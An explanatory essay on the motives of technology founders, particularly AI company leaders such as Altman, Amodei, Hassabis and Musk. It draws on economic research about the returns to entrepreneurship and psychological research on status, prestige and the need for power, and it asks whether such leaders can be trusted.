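# Why technology founders seek power, status and a place in history, and what it means for trusting them

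## What does it mean to want to be the most important person in history?

In May 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told the *Financial Times* that he had the "coolest, most important job maybe in history". The interviewer, whose article also ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2025), thought he sounded "like a man convinced of his own destiny". Altman's claim was about the job, and nobody in the interview, including Altman, called him the most important person in history.

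His remark bears on the old question of why many technology founders keep working, competing and courting attention long after they have more money than they could spend. (A founder is a person who starts a company and shapes its early aims, whether or not they are still its chief executive.) Some explanations focus on the founders' own psychology, and others on the investors and business culture around them. The answer matters in practice for the heads of AI companies, because employees, governments and the public have to decide how far to rely on these people.

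### The companies and what they are building

The leading companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

As of December 2026, Altman still heads OpenAI. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which is now listed on Nasdaq (Faridi, *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and chairs it, while Koray Kavukcuoglu runs it day to day. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI. It merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, and took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, *xAI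 is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). In October he announced another new name, SpaceXSI, according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, put its AI businesses under a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

These men make very large claims for the technology. Pillay's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (2025) reports that Hassabis compares its likely effect on society to that of fire or electricity, and that Amodei expects AI systems by 2030 to resemble a new country full of highly intelligent people. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which machines begin to speed up their own development. He added, "I've been waiting for this my whole life." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human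 history is here* (2026), which collected such remarks, cautions that even very fast progress inside the companies could take far longer to change daily life.

A founder who calls a technology the most consequential in history is also describing his own importance, which is some reason to discount the claim. But if it is even partly right, a handful of people are directing something that could reshape civilisation, a prospect that founders of ordinary software firms never had. Hassabis himself said in February 2025 that there is "probably too much" responsibility on the people leading the technology, and he told Fortune (2026) that the makers of AI should not all come from "20 square miles of the U.S."

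### Five things a founder may want

"Ambition" can mean wanting at least five different things. Wealth is money and what it buys. Power is control over outcomes and resources that other people care about. Status is the respect and deference that other people give voluntarily, so a founder cannot get it by giving employees orders. Fame means that many people know who someone is, during their life or after it. A legacy is a lasting effect on the world that people remember someone for after their death.

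Power, fame, status, wealth and legacy are different things, but successful founders tend to gain several at once, which makes it hard to tell which one they wanted. Other people can easily have one without another. A ruler who governs in secret through a figurehead has power without fame. Gregor Mendel became famous for his work on heredity only after other botanists took it up in 1900, 16 years after his death, so his fame gave him no power. A swindler who appears in every newspaper has fame but very little status. A surgeon may have great status because all her colleagues consult her, even if she is unknown outside the hospital. An heir living quietly on a trust fund has wealth and perhaps none of the others. An anonymous donor who endows a hospital has half of a legacy, since the effect lasts but nobody knows who gave the money.

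In August 2026, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He kept his fame, including a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, while daily control of the lab and its Gemini models passed to Kavukcuoglu, who is much less famous. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close, that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity, and that he would spend more time on drug discovery. This sounds as if he was trading power for a legacy. But *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a restructuring that followed model delays and a string of senior departures, so the choice may not have been entirely his.

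Someone who wants to be the most important person in history wants to leave a legacy greater than anyone else's. Many people can be rich or leave something lasting behind, but only one can come first. If a rival cures the diseases or builds AGI, this person loses what they wanted, even though the rest of the world gains just as much as if this person had done it.

### Would a rival do?

Wanting a great thing to happen is different from wanting to be the person who does it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the founder would be content if a rival did it just as quickly and carefully. A founder who wanted only the result should be pleased, and perhaps relieved to be spared the work. Any disappointment would come from wanting to be the one who did it, and most people would feel some. Scientists, for example, commonly want both the cure and the credit. The test is therefore better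 at showing how much of a motive is personal than at sorting people into the selfless and the vain.

Founders sometimes explain their ambitions in terms of the work and sometimes in terms of leading. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer told Altman that he looked like an "incredibly ambitious young man" positioning himself to build a transformative technology, and asked for his personal reason. Altman began with AGI and what he had always believed about working out how to build it. In a talk published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis was asked what connected the parts of his career. He first said he enjoyed work that joins creativity and technology, and later described AI and AGI as the most important thing to work on. Zuckerberg wrote that he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way", as quoted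 in The Spectator Australia. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) says that Altman and Hassabis promised to be careful custodians of AI, yet "both also wanted to be first".

OpenAI's 2018 charter came close to requiring the company to put the safe arrival of AGI ahead of being the one to build it. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed this clause among the things that kept the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. The principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.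 OpenAI acknowledged in those principles that it had become a much larger force in the world. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* also found that the focus had shifted towards the economic benefits of AI and who receives them.

Neither document reliably shows what Altman felt. The 2018 promise required nothing of OpenAI until a rival got close, and OpenAI would decide which rivals were safety-conscious. Still, a company that makes such a promise gives outsiders something to hold it to, and they can notice if it drops the promise.

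The test is weakened by the phrase "equally well", because a founder can nearly always reply that the rival would do it worse. Fortune (2023) reported that when Musk entered the field in 2023, he said the choice was to be "a spectator or a participant", that a spectator could do little to influence the outcome, and that he did not want one company to dominate. A founder could sincerely want power for these reasons without wanting credit. But someone who simply wanted to win would also give them, so telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the founder's own account.

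### How outsiders infer a motive

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence of what founders want, but founders always have an audience when they make them. Talk of transforming humanity attracts staff and investors whether or not the speaker means it, and Altman describes his role as OpenAI's "marketing division". In a July 2025 essay excerpted in Axios' *Shield your eyes* (2025), Zuckerberg looks forward to "a new era of personal empowerment" in which everyone has their own superintelligence. He may believe this, but the vision also suits a company whose products are for individuals. Helen Toner, who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023, told Pillay there is often a gap between the idealism of such statements and the "hard-nosed business logic" behind decisions. People can also be wrong about themselves. Altman told the *Financial Times* that competitiveness was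 not one of his defining features, but the interviewer noticed that he relished talk of winning.

Private documents avoid some of this, since the writer is not performing for the public. The best-known examples are the emails that OpenAI's founders exchanged in 2017 about who should control the company. But a founder emailing a co-founder can be trying to gain an advantage in a negotiation, and an email reflects only what its writer chose to say that day. These documents also tend to become public through lawsuits and leaks, so one side of a dispute has often chosen which ones the public sees.

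Motives are harder to fake when acting on them requires a sacrifice. In September 2026 OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public that year, citing AI safety (Curry, *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*, 2026). Altman said at the time that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). The delay has real disadvantages for OpenAI, partly because it may leave more room for Anthropic. But staying private also keeps the company free of public shareholders, so the same decision would suit a chief executive who wanted to keep control as well as one who cared about safety.

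Musk's bid of nearly $100 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI is just as ambiguous. He said he wanted to return OpenAI to its nonprofit roots. The Week's *Musk vs. Altman* points out that the bid also made it much more expensive for Altman to convert OpenAI into a for-profit company, and Altman said that Musk, in suing him, was "trying to slow down a competitor". When founders give something up, we know that they wanted something else more, but we can seldom tell what it was.

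Then there is what other people report. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, condenses the journalist Kevin Roose's account of what drives three of these men, drawn from Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*, interviews and podcasts. Amodei appears as a man who thinks he is building something like the atomic bomb and must get there before reckless people do. Hassabis is trying to recapture his "magic and glory". Altman is a gifted seller whose purpose remains a mystery, and former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things. (When the *Financial Times* raised a similar criticism, Altman would admit only that he prefers to avoid conflict.)

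Colleagues see things that outsiders can't, and a complaint many of them make independently deserves weight. But some of these colleagues left after a dispute, and some now run competitors. VandeHei's readers get the word "glory" through two writers, not from Hassabis himself. This kind of testimony also doesn't support a diagnosis such as narcissism, which requires proper measurement.

The case for any one motive is therefore strongest when the different kinds of evidence agree and the founder's conduct would have been odd under the other explanations. For most of the people named here, the public record does not meet this demanding standard.

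### What trustworthiness consists of

People ask about founders' motives mainly because they want to know whether to trust them. The reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz put that question in the title of their *New Yorker* article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", which they discuss in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). They write in the article, excerpted by Readwise, that OpenAI's founding premise required a chief executive of uncommon integrity because the technology might be the most dangerous invention in human history.

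Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and goodwill that make it reasonable to rely on someone who could do harm. For a founder who runs an AI company, competence includes being able to judge whether a system is safe to release. Honesty means that what the founder tells the board, regulators and the public matches what the founder knows. Goodwill means giving real weight to the interests of the people who would be harmed, especially when those interests conflict with the founder's.

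A founder's motives bear most directly on goodwill. They also bear on honesty, since a person who badly wants to win has more reason to shade the truth, but a founder who craves glory may still be scrupulously honest and very able. A founder who wants nothing personally may also misjudge a dangerous system. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, Musk vouched for Ilya Sutskever, the board member who had reportedly led the move. According to Fortune (2023), Musk wrote that Sutskever "has a good moral compass and does not seek power" and would not have acted so drastically unless he felt it was absolutely necessary. Even if Musk was right, this is evidence only of goodwill, because a person who doesn't seek power can still be mistaken about what is necessary.

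The *Financial Times* interviewer asked Altman why society should trust "a handful of AI men" to shape the future. Altman answered that the people developing the technology were "committed to meeting the gravity of the moment with responsible technology". The interviewer understandably thought this unlikely to convince, since an untrustworthy founder could give the same assurance of goodwill as easily as a trustworthy one.

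Knowing a founder's motives is not enough to tell whether the founder's claims about the technology are true. Some critics suspect that AI executives warn of catastrophe to raise their own status and attract investment. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page written to accompany a book about the danger of superintelligent AI, replies that arguing about executives' schemes cannot show whether the danger is real. The same applies to hopeful predictions. Outsiders can at least partly check claims about the technology by examining the technology itself. They need to know about the founder's character when they cannot check, for example when the head of a company says its newest system is safe and only the company has seen what it does.

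## Does money explain what founders do?

Economists usually assume that people start companies to make money. Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist who saw entrepreneurs as the source of economic change, described three further motives in *The Theory of Economic Development* (1934). The first is "the dream and the will to found a private kingdom". The second is the will to conquer, which makes people want to beat others and value winning more than its rewards. The third is the joy of creating and getting things done. *Where the Jobs Are* uses this passage as an epigraph. An essay from NYU Stern also quotes Schumpeter's view that the typical entrepreneur is "more self-centered than other types", because his work consists of breaking up old traditions and making new ones.

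A private kingdom is a form of power, and conquest puts a founder above rivals. The joy of creating requires a founder to do the work, but not to rule or beat anyone.

Schumpeter offered this as psychology, without data. Later economists approached the question indirectly, by asking whether founding a company pays well enough to justify the risk. If it doesn't, founders may be getting something besides money from it.

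### How well founding pays

Hamilton (2000), in *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, used a 1984 household survey to compare the earnings of self-employed Americans with those of similar employees. After ten years in business, the median self-employed person earned 35% less than they could have expected from a job. The gap was similar across industries and across three measures of self-employment income, and Hamilton found that lower ability among those who left jobs to work for themselves did not explain it. He concluded that people accept lower earnings in return for benefits such as being their own boss. His result is for the median, though, and the average, which a few very successful owners can pull up, depended on which measure of income he used.

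In *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen (2002) studied what owners earned on the money they had invested in their businesses. They looked at private equity, which here means ownership of any company whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. They used four national surveys conducted between 1989 and 1998, each of about 4,000 households, and national accounts going back to 1952.

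These owners were taking large risks. About 75% of all private equity belonged to households with at least half their net worth in it, and the typical owner's household kept most of its private equity in one company that it helped to manage. Only about 34% of private firms survived their first ten years. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen estimated that owners should want roughly ten percentage points a year more than the stock market returns to compensate for this risk. But private companies returned no more on average than public ones.

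Most of these businesses were tiny compared with a technology giant. The median one was worth $25,000 and had two workers, including the owner. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, studied founders who had raised venture capital, which is money that specialist funds invest in young companies in exchange for part ownership. Such founders take a below-market salary and hope for a large payment at the exit, when the company is sold or lists on a stock exchange. Over about 20 years, the average founder received $5.8 million at exit, but almost three-quarters received nothing and a few received more than a billion dollars.

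### Why $5.8 million can be worth almost nothing

Hall and Woodward calculated that a moderately risk-averse founder would value this prospect at only slightly more than zero at the time of founding.

Suppose a woman with $1 million can start a company that has one chance in four of paying her $23.2 million and otherwise pays nothing. The average payoff is $5.8 million. An extra dollar matters less to people the more they already have, and economists describe how much less with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Hall and Woodward's founder has a coefficient of two, which means that doubling her wealth makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much to her. The utility of wealth W, meaning how much good it does her, is then −1/W. With wealth in millions of dollars, her expected utility from founding the company is:

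0.75 × (−1/1) + 0.25 × (−1/24.2) = −0.760

She would be just as happy with a guaranteed $1.315 million, since −1/1.315 is also −0.760. The venture is therefore worth about $315,000 to her, or 5% of its average payoff.

She also has to give up part of her salary. At $60,000 a year for four years, that leaves her with $760,000 if the company fails and $23.96 million if it succeeds. This gamble is equivalent, for her, to a guaranteed $1.003 million, so she is only about $3,000 better off than if she had kept her job.

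The problem is that she gets nothing in three cases out of four, and a bigger payoff hardly helps. Multiplying the payoff by ten would raise the venture's value to her, before subtracting her lost salary, from $315,000 to only $331,000. A venture fund with stakes in hundreds of such companies avoids this problem because about a quarter of them will pay off, so its average return per company will be close to the expected return. The founder has only one company. She could spread her risk by selling most of her shares early, but investors usually want her wealth to depend on the company so that she keeps working for its success.

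Founders' payoffs look even more lopsided in more recent data. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) covers about 96,000 start-ups and 180,000 founders from 1987 to 2021. In that sample, 84% of founders got nothing at exit, and the top 2% took 80% of the value. Some founders had left too early to benefit when their company did well. The average payoff was equivalent to about $460,000 a year after tax. Even so, someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of one, who minds risk less than Hall and Woodward's founder, would give up at most $60,000 a year in wages for a chance at a founder's payoff.

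These calculations depend on how long the founder's salary stays low. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2020) found that founders' pay rises substantially once the company has built its first product. When they allowed for this, founding a venture-backed company became worth more than zero to nearly all potential founders with a reasonable dislike of risk. It is still a poor bargain compared with its average payoff, but it can be a rational choice for somebody who wants money.

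### Rich or king

Once the company is running, founders face a second choice between money and other things. *Sometimes it's good to be a sellout* (Lewis, 2011) describes how Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, sorted founders into two types. A "king" wants to build an empire and change the world, while a "rich" founder wants to make money and grow the company as much as possible. Being both is hard because a growing company needs money and experienced people, and those who supply them want a say in how it is run.

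*The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) describes how Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, raised two large rounds of venture capital and gave the investors three of the five board seats. The board then replaced him as chief executive with a more experienced manager, who sold the company for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admits that he could never have created so much value himself, but he painfully regretted the decisions that had led to his replacement. By contrast, the founder of Steria, a French computer-services company, refused outside investment because he wanted to remain "master of his own destiny". He stayed in charge, but his company grew much more slowly.

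Wasserman tested whether this was a general pattern using surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups from 2005 to 2012. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held more than half of the board seats. He then compared this score with the value investors put on the company at its latest funding round, allowing for its age, staff and type of investors.

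Wasserman's statistical estimates imply that each extra point of founder control went with a 14.6% to 18.0% lower valuation. He reports the reduction as 17.1% to 22.0%, but those figures are how much more a company was worth with one point less. The difference was not significant in companies up to two years old, when a company may most need its founder's own skills.

The smaller estimate comes from following the same companies over several surveys. This accounts for fixed differences between companies, such as the quality of the original idea, but not for changes in a company's prospects. When a product starts to sell, investors value the company more highly and are more willing to put money in and take board seats. Founders would then lose control as their companies gained value, even if their control did no harm. Wasserman acknowledges that control and value may each affect the other,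 and that some founders stay in control only because they tried to attract investors and failed.

Many founders who lose control also never agreed to trade it for money. In his talk *Founder's Dilemmas*, Wasserman says that nearly half of founders are no longer chief executive about four years in, and that boards fired three-quarters of those replaced. A founder who keeps the job may believe, rightly or wrongly, that the company will be worth more under their leadership, in which case they haven't knowingly given up money for control.

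A company's value is also different from its founder's wealth. Someone who owns 60% of a $10 million company is richer than someone who owns 20% of a $20 million one. The 2017 study did not measure what founders' own stakes were worth. Wasserman says in the talk that founders who kept both the top job and control of the board had stakes worth only 52% as much as those who kept neither. This figure is closer to what keeping control costs a founder, but it compares the averages of different groups of founders. Some may have kept control because nobody else wanted it.

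The most famous founders may not have to choose between money and control. Axios' *The founder control premium* (2021) observed that investors no longer seemed to mark down companies dominated by a single founder, and cited Tesla as one that traded at a premium. If investors will pay extra for a founder in charge, keeping control can also make the founder richer, so we can't tell from that decision which of the two the founder wanted.

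### Could founders still be in it for the money?

People can want money badly and still make a bad bet. The woman in the example above would find her venture barely worthwhile with a one-in-four chance of success. If she wrongly thought the chance was three in four, she would value the venture at nearly $1.8 million, even after subtracting her lost salary. Overconfidence like this would explain low returns without any wish for power or glory, and so would a taste for long shots, like that of lottery players. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen mention both as possible explanations, alongside the non-financial rewards of running a business.

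Kartashova (2014), in *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited*, applied Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen's method to later surveys and found that private companies returned much more than public ones between 1999 and 2007, though the gap narrowed during the financial crisis and its aftermath. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen's earlier result seems to have depended on the 1990s, when the stock market did exceptionally well. The higher average return makes owning a private company less puzzling, though it doesn't protect an owner who has everything invested in one.

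Another objection is that founders can quit if their business does badly. Imagine ten employees who each try running a business. Eight of them earn $20,000 a year less than before and go back to a job after two years. The other two earn $30,000 a year more for 20 years. In the first year most of the ten seem to have made a mistake, but over time the two successes gain $1.2 million between them, while the eight failures lose only $320,000. A survey of incomes in a single year can't show this.

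Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, argued that earlier researchers had made this mistake. According to Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur’s Livelihood If Failing in Business?*, he followed 5,415 people between 1980 and 2012 and found that almost 52% of spells of entrepreneurship lasted less than two years. People who had been self-employed at some point earned slightly more over their lifetimes than people who never had. Dillon and Stanton likewise found that counting the option to return to paid work reversed the conclusion that the median man should expect to earn less from self-employment.

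Data on the self-employed are also an imperfect guide to founders, because they cover window cleaners as well as people who build large firms. Owners who incorporate, making the business a separate legal entity, are closer to the people Schumpeter had in mind. They tend to earn more than they did as employees, while the self-employed who don't incorporate tend to earn less. Surveys may also understate what self-employed people earn, and Wasserman notes that correcting for this narrows Hamilton's gap but doesn't close it.

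Together these replies badly weaken the claim that ordinary founders must be giving up a lot of money for something else. They are less able to explain the choices of venture-backed founders, who face much more extreme odds, though overconfidence and rising pay could account for much of those choices too.

### What is left for other motives

Low pay is weak evidence for any particular motive. Economists who infer a non-financial reward usually estimate what founders gave up and assume they got something of equal value in return. If they misjudge the founders' earnings or expectations, their estimate of the reward will be wrong by the same amount.

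Asking founders is more direct. Wasserman cites research finding that independence and challenge mattered more than financial gain to MIT graduates who had started technology companies. Founders may have reason to flatter themselves in such surveys by playing down money, but they can also have reason to exaggerate its importance to them. In another study he cites, two founders said they had trouble raising venture capital because investors thought they didn't care enough about money.

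Even if we take these answers at face value, wanting independence is very different from wanting a private kingdom, because someone who only wants to avoid having a boss can work alone, while power requires other people. So even if Hamilton's self-employed workers did accept less money to be their own boss, that does little to explain why somebody would want to run a company that could reshape the world.

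These findings are even harder to apply to billionaires. The studies are about why people would put their livelihoods at risk, but someone with $10 billion can lose $100 million on a new company without living any differently, so poor returns would not show that they had sacrificed much. The puzzle with billionaires is why they keep working at all. On the assumptions of the earlier example, an extra dollar is worth ten billion times less to someone with $10 billion than to someone with $100,000. The wish to buy more things for themselves can hardly be what keeps billionaires working.

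Founders who are already billionaires may still want more money. Another few billion dollars can pay for data centres, a rival company or political influence, and can move them up the list of the world's richest people. At this level, money is partly a means to power and a measure of status, so wanting it is hard to separate from wanting power or status.

Founders who reach the top while keeping control are also very rare. About 0.4% of founders who first raised venture capital between 1990 and 2012 took their company public and then stayed on as chief executive, with voting control, for three years. Many who mainly wanted a comfortable fortune would have sold along the way. Those who didn't sell were probably more likely to care about being in charge, though some may simply have expected the company to become far more valuable.

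Founders' choices after a first big success may therefore be more informative than their reasons for starting. Cirne later founded another software company, New Relic. This time he had no co-founder and used his own money for as long as he could. He made sure to keep control of the board and remain chief executive, which Wasserman writes he did even "at the expense of growing more value".

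## Why would a rich and powerful person want more power, status and fame?

Cirne insisted on control after losing it once, but many founders who have never lost control also keep striving for more power, status or fame. Psychologists offer three main explanations. Successful people may want to gain still more respect, to have an effect on other people, or to have part of themselves survive their death.

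### Does everybody want status?

In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) ask whether people need status, as they need food, or merely want it, as a child wants ice cream. They argue that people give status to someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. Because seeming useful is enough, a confident but incompetent person can have high status.

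"Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?" sets four criteria for calling a motive fundamental. Satisfying it must affect people's long-term well-being and health, not just their mood. It must drive many kinds of behaviour. People must want the thing for its own sake. The motive must also appear in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

Fairly good evidence links status to well-being. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with higher status were happier, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45, which is large for this kind of research. When business students graduated and took jobs, their happiness rose or fell with their status. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted people's emotions better than any other need the researchers measured.

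The third criterion is more controversial, because some psychologists think people want status only to be liked and accepted. Anderson and colleagues reply that status still predicted well-being in every study that controlled for how accepted people felt. People will even risk being liked less to protect their status. For example, they avoid asking for help because it might make them look incompetent, even though asking can make others like them more.

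This reply deals only with acceptance, but people might want high status partly because it also brings influence and better access to scarce resources. There is also less evidence that the motive is universal, since few researchers have compared cultures.

Even if the desire for status is fundamental and nearly everyone wants respect, that doesn't explain why one person starts a rocket company while another is happy to be the most admired teacher in a school. Anderson and colleagues accept that some people want status much more than others, and they list the reasons as a question for future research.

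### When status increases the appetite for status

Being respected may not reduce people's desire for respect the way a meal reduces hunger. In one experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, researchers told randomly chosen people to imagine, before a negotiation, that they were among the most respected figures in their industry. These people then cared more than other participants about whether their negotiating partner showed them respect.

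In another experiment, people played games in which they could give money to a group fund. The researchers told some randomly chosen players that their group found them highly prestigious, and told others that it found them only moderately prestigious. The first set gave more in the next round and the second set gave less. Having status therefore seems to have made people work harder for it, in this case by being generous.

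People with high status also seem to have more to fear from losing it. Students who were more respected in their dormitory had a larger rise in the stress hormone cortisol when they had to give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of others. Professional baseball players performed worse after losing a salary dispute, and the drop was largest among those who had won the most honours. Other researchers found that people will pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it. A famous founder could therefore keep striving out of fear of losing status, even without wanting more of it.

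In *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* (2020), Cameron Anderson, John Angus Hildreth and Daron Sharps tested whether having high status makes people want status more. Across five studies, people who had high status in their own groups, or whom the researchers had randomly assigned to a high-status position, wanted status more than people with low status did. This was partly because they felt more confident that they could get it or keep it.

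That reason makes the result harder to apply to billionaires. If people with low status want status less because they think they can't get it, the difference between the two groups may come partly from people at the bottom giving up. The result would not show that someone who is already famous wants status more with each new success. To show that, researchers would have to follow people near the top as they rose further.

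Wealthier people also report wanting more wealth and status. University of Queensland's *The more you have, the more you want?* (2019) describes a study of more than 175,000 people. Zhechen Wang, who led the study, blames economic inequality partly on an "insatiable desire among the rich to amass more". An article by the researchers for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, suggests that rich people are more likely to define themselves by their wealth, so their self-worth comes to depend on getting more. But people who badly want money are also more likely to become rich, and a survey taken at one time can't easily show whether the wealth or the desire came first.

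A more recent study followed the same people over time, though only for a month. *Status fuels narcissism and narcissism fuels the chase for status* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Christian Jordan and Nikhila Mahadevan surveyed 528 Canadian students three times, two weeks apart. They measured grandiose narcissism, a personality trait of self-importance, entitlement and hunger for admiration. When students scored higher on it than they usually did, their desire for status was stronger two weeks later. Students who felt they had status, or who strongly wanted it, also tended to become more narcissistic.

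When students felt liked and accepted, by contrast, their narcissism tended to fall over the next two weeks. Jordan calls the findings preliminary because they varied with the questionnaire used and the students rated their own status. If founders respond the same way, fame could make them want more admiration, while close friends could make them want less.

### Why everyone can't come first

Everyone in a country can become richer at once, but they can't all move up the wealth ranking. If two founders each go from $10 billion to $100 billion, both can buy much more than before, but neither has overtaken the other. Anderson and colleagues suggest that this is why average happiness in a country often doesn't rise as its income grows.

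People mostly compare themselves with those around them. Anderson and colleagues point out that wealth alone won't earn a person extra respect from someone just as wealthy. A billionaire who mostly meets other billionaires would therefore need some other distinction to stand out, and being the first to build AGI would be an obvious one.

This matters only if people want to be respected more than others, not merely to be respected. Anderson and Hildreth (2016) tested this in *Striving for superiority*. They put 226 students in groups of five and had them rate one another's status from fake personality scores. They then showed each student made-up ratings, in which the student had received either 4 or 6 out of 7 and the other members had averaged either 4 or 6.

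Students felt no better when everyone had a 6 than when everyone had a 4. They felt best when they had a 6 and the others had a 4, though the difference from everyone having a 6 narrowly missed statistical significance. Narcissistic students were no more competitive in this way than the rest.

In a second study, Anderson and Hildreth asked 715 Americans to choose between two imaginary groups. In group A, the participant's own status would be 5 and everyone else's would average 6. In group B, everyone else's would average 4, but in most versions of the question the participant's own status would also be lower than in group A. Each participant saw one version.

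| Own status in group B (others average 4) | Share who chose group B |
|---|---|
| 5.00 | 75% |
| 4.75 | 66% |
| 4.50 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 27% |

Anderson and Hildreth summarised these choices with a number, γ, that measures how much people care about their relative position. Suppose that someone with status x, in a group where others average y, gets satisfaction of x/y^γ. If γ is 0, only the person's own status matters. If γ is 1, only the ratio between their status and other people's matters. Someone who finds the two groups equally attractive must have:

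γ = ln(x in B / x in A) / ln(y in B / y in A)

For the third version in the table, this is ln(4.5/5) / ln(4/6), or 0.26. Anyone who chose group B in that version therefore has a γ above 0.26. Across all seven versions, Anderson and Hildreth estimated an average γ of 0.52, so people gave relative and absolute status roughly equal weight.

The table also shows how much status people would give up to be just above the others. At 4.08, a person has almost a full point less status than in group A but moves from below the average to slightly above it, and 53% were willing to make that trade. In the last three versions, the person would be below the others in either group, and most people preferred group A.

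People can't easily know what 4.08 points of respect would feel like, so these answers may be a poor guide to what they would do in real life. Still, both studies suggest that ordinary people, not only vain ones, may be disappointed when everybody else does equally well. Circumstances may also strengthen the wish to get ahead. Wang, Jetten and Steffens (2023) found that economic inequality makes people want wealth and status more. Their paper, *Restless in an Unequal World*, reports two experiments, with 321 and 596 participants, and correlational studies.

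### Dominance and prestige

People can gain status through dominance, which means using force or threats, or through prestige, which comes from skill or knowledge that others admire. Henrich and Gil-White argue in *The evolution of prestige* (2001) that prestige evolved because humans learn so much by copying one another.

Suppose one hunter in a village catches far more than the rest. A young hunter who copies him will eat better, and will learn more by watching him up close, so the young hunter has good reason to flatter him and do him favours in return for his company. Newcomers who can't yet judge anyone's hunting can save time by copying whoever others defer to, so the best hunter also attracts admirers who have never seen him hunt.

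A successful founder could become famous well beyond the people who can judge the founder's work, because people may copy each other's admiration. A young programmer, for example, may admire a chief executive mainly because investors and other programmers do. This makes prestige only a rough guide to ability.

*Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) contrasts two men who reached the top of American business, Henry Ford II and Warren Buffett. Ford, who ran the Ford Motor Company for decades, humiliated and punished employees at will, and reminded those who contradicted him that "My name is on the building." Buffett is known for trusting his executives, and business leaders travel to Nebraska for his advice.

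To see whether both approaches work among ordinary people, Cheng and colleagues had groups of strangers complete a task together and then rate one another. Members rated as dominant had more influence over the group, and so did members rated as prestigious. The group liked the prestigious members and disliked the dominant ones. In a second study, eye tracking showed that people watching clips of these groups looked longer at both kinds of leader than at other members.

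Cheng and colleagues treat dominance and prestige as strategies rather than types of person. Earlier ratings of the two were almost unrelated, so we can't predict well whether someone intimidates people from how admired they are. A founder could win over engineers through technical skill and frighten executives by threatening to fire them.

Some researchers doubt that dominance works outside particular settings. Anderson and colleagues note that many studies found no benefit from it, and suggest that people may turn to intimidation after failing to win respect. A brief meeting between strangers also can't show whether a group would tolerate a bully for years. In a company, though, employees may do so because the bully controls their jobs.

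People who want prestige have good reason to hide it. *Be careful what you wish for* (Choi and Anderson, 2024) found in five studies with 1,811 participants that people give less status to those who seem to want it. In one study, 606 adults read about a hard-working, pleasant colleague who made sacrifices for the organisation. Some read that the colleague was driven by a desire for status, some that the colleague wanted to achieve things, and others read nothing about motives. Participants respected the status-seeker least, even though the colleague behaved the same way in every version.

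In two other studies, in which people rated their real co-workers, the effect was small and arose mainly because people thought those who wanted status were more selfish. So a founder who wanted admiration would do better to deny wanting it and talk about the work, which is one more reason not to rely on founders' own accounts of their motives.

### The need for power

Some people would rather be in charge than be admired. *Asymmetric Effects of Holding Power Versus Status* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research suggesting that power without status causes conflict with other people, but status without power does not. Someone who mainly wanted to be admired and avoid conflict would therefore have little reason to seek power.

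The psychologist David McClelland thought people differ in their need for power, a stable desire to have an impact on others. He didn't trust people to report this desire accurately, so he inferred it from stories they wrote. A researcher shows someone pictures, such as one of a ship's captain talking to another man, and gives them a few minutes to write a story about each. Trained coders then search the stories for signs of concern with power.

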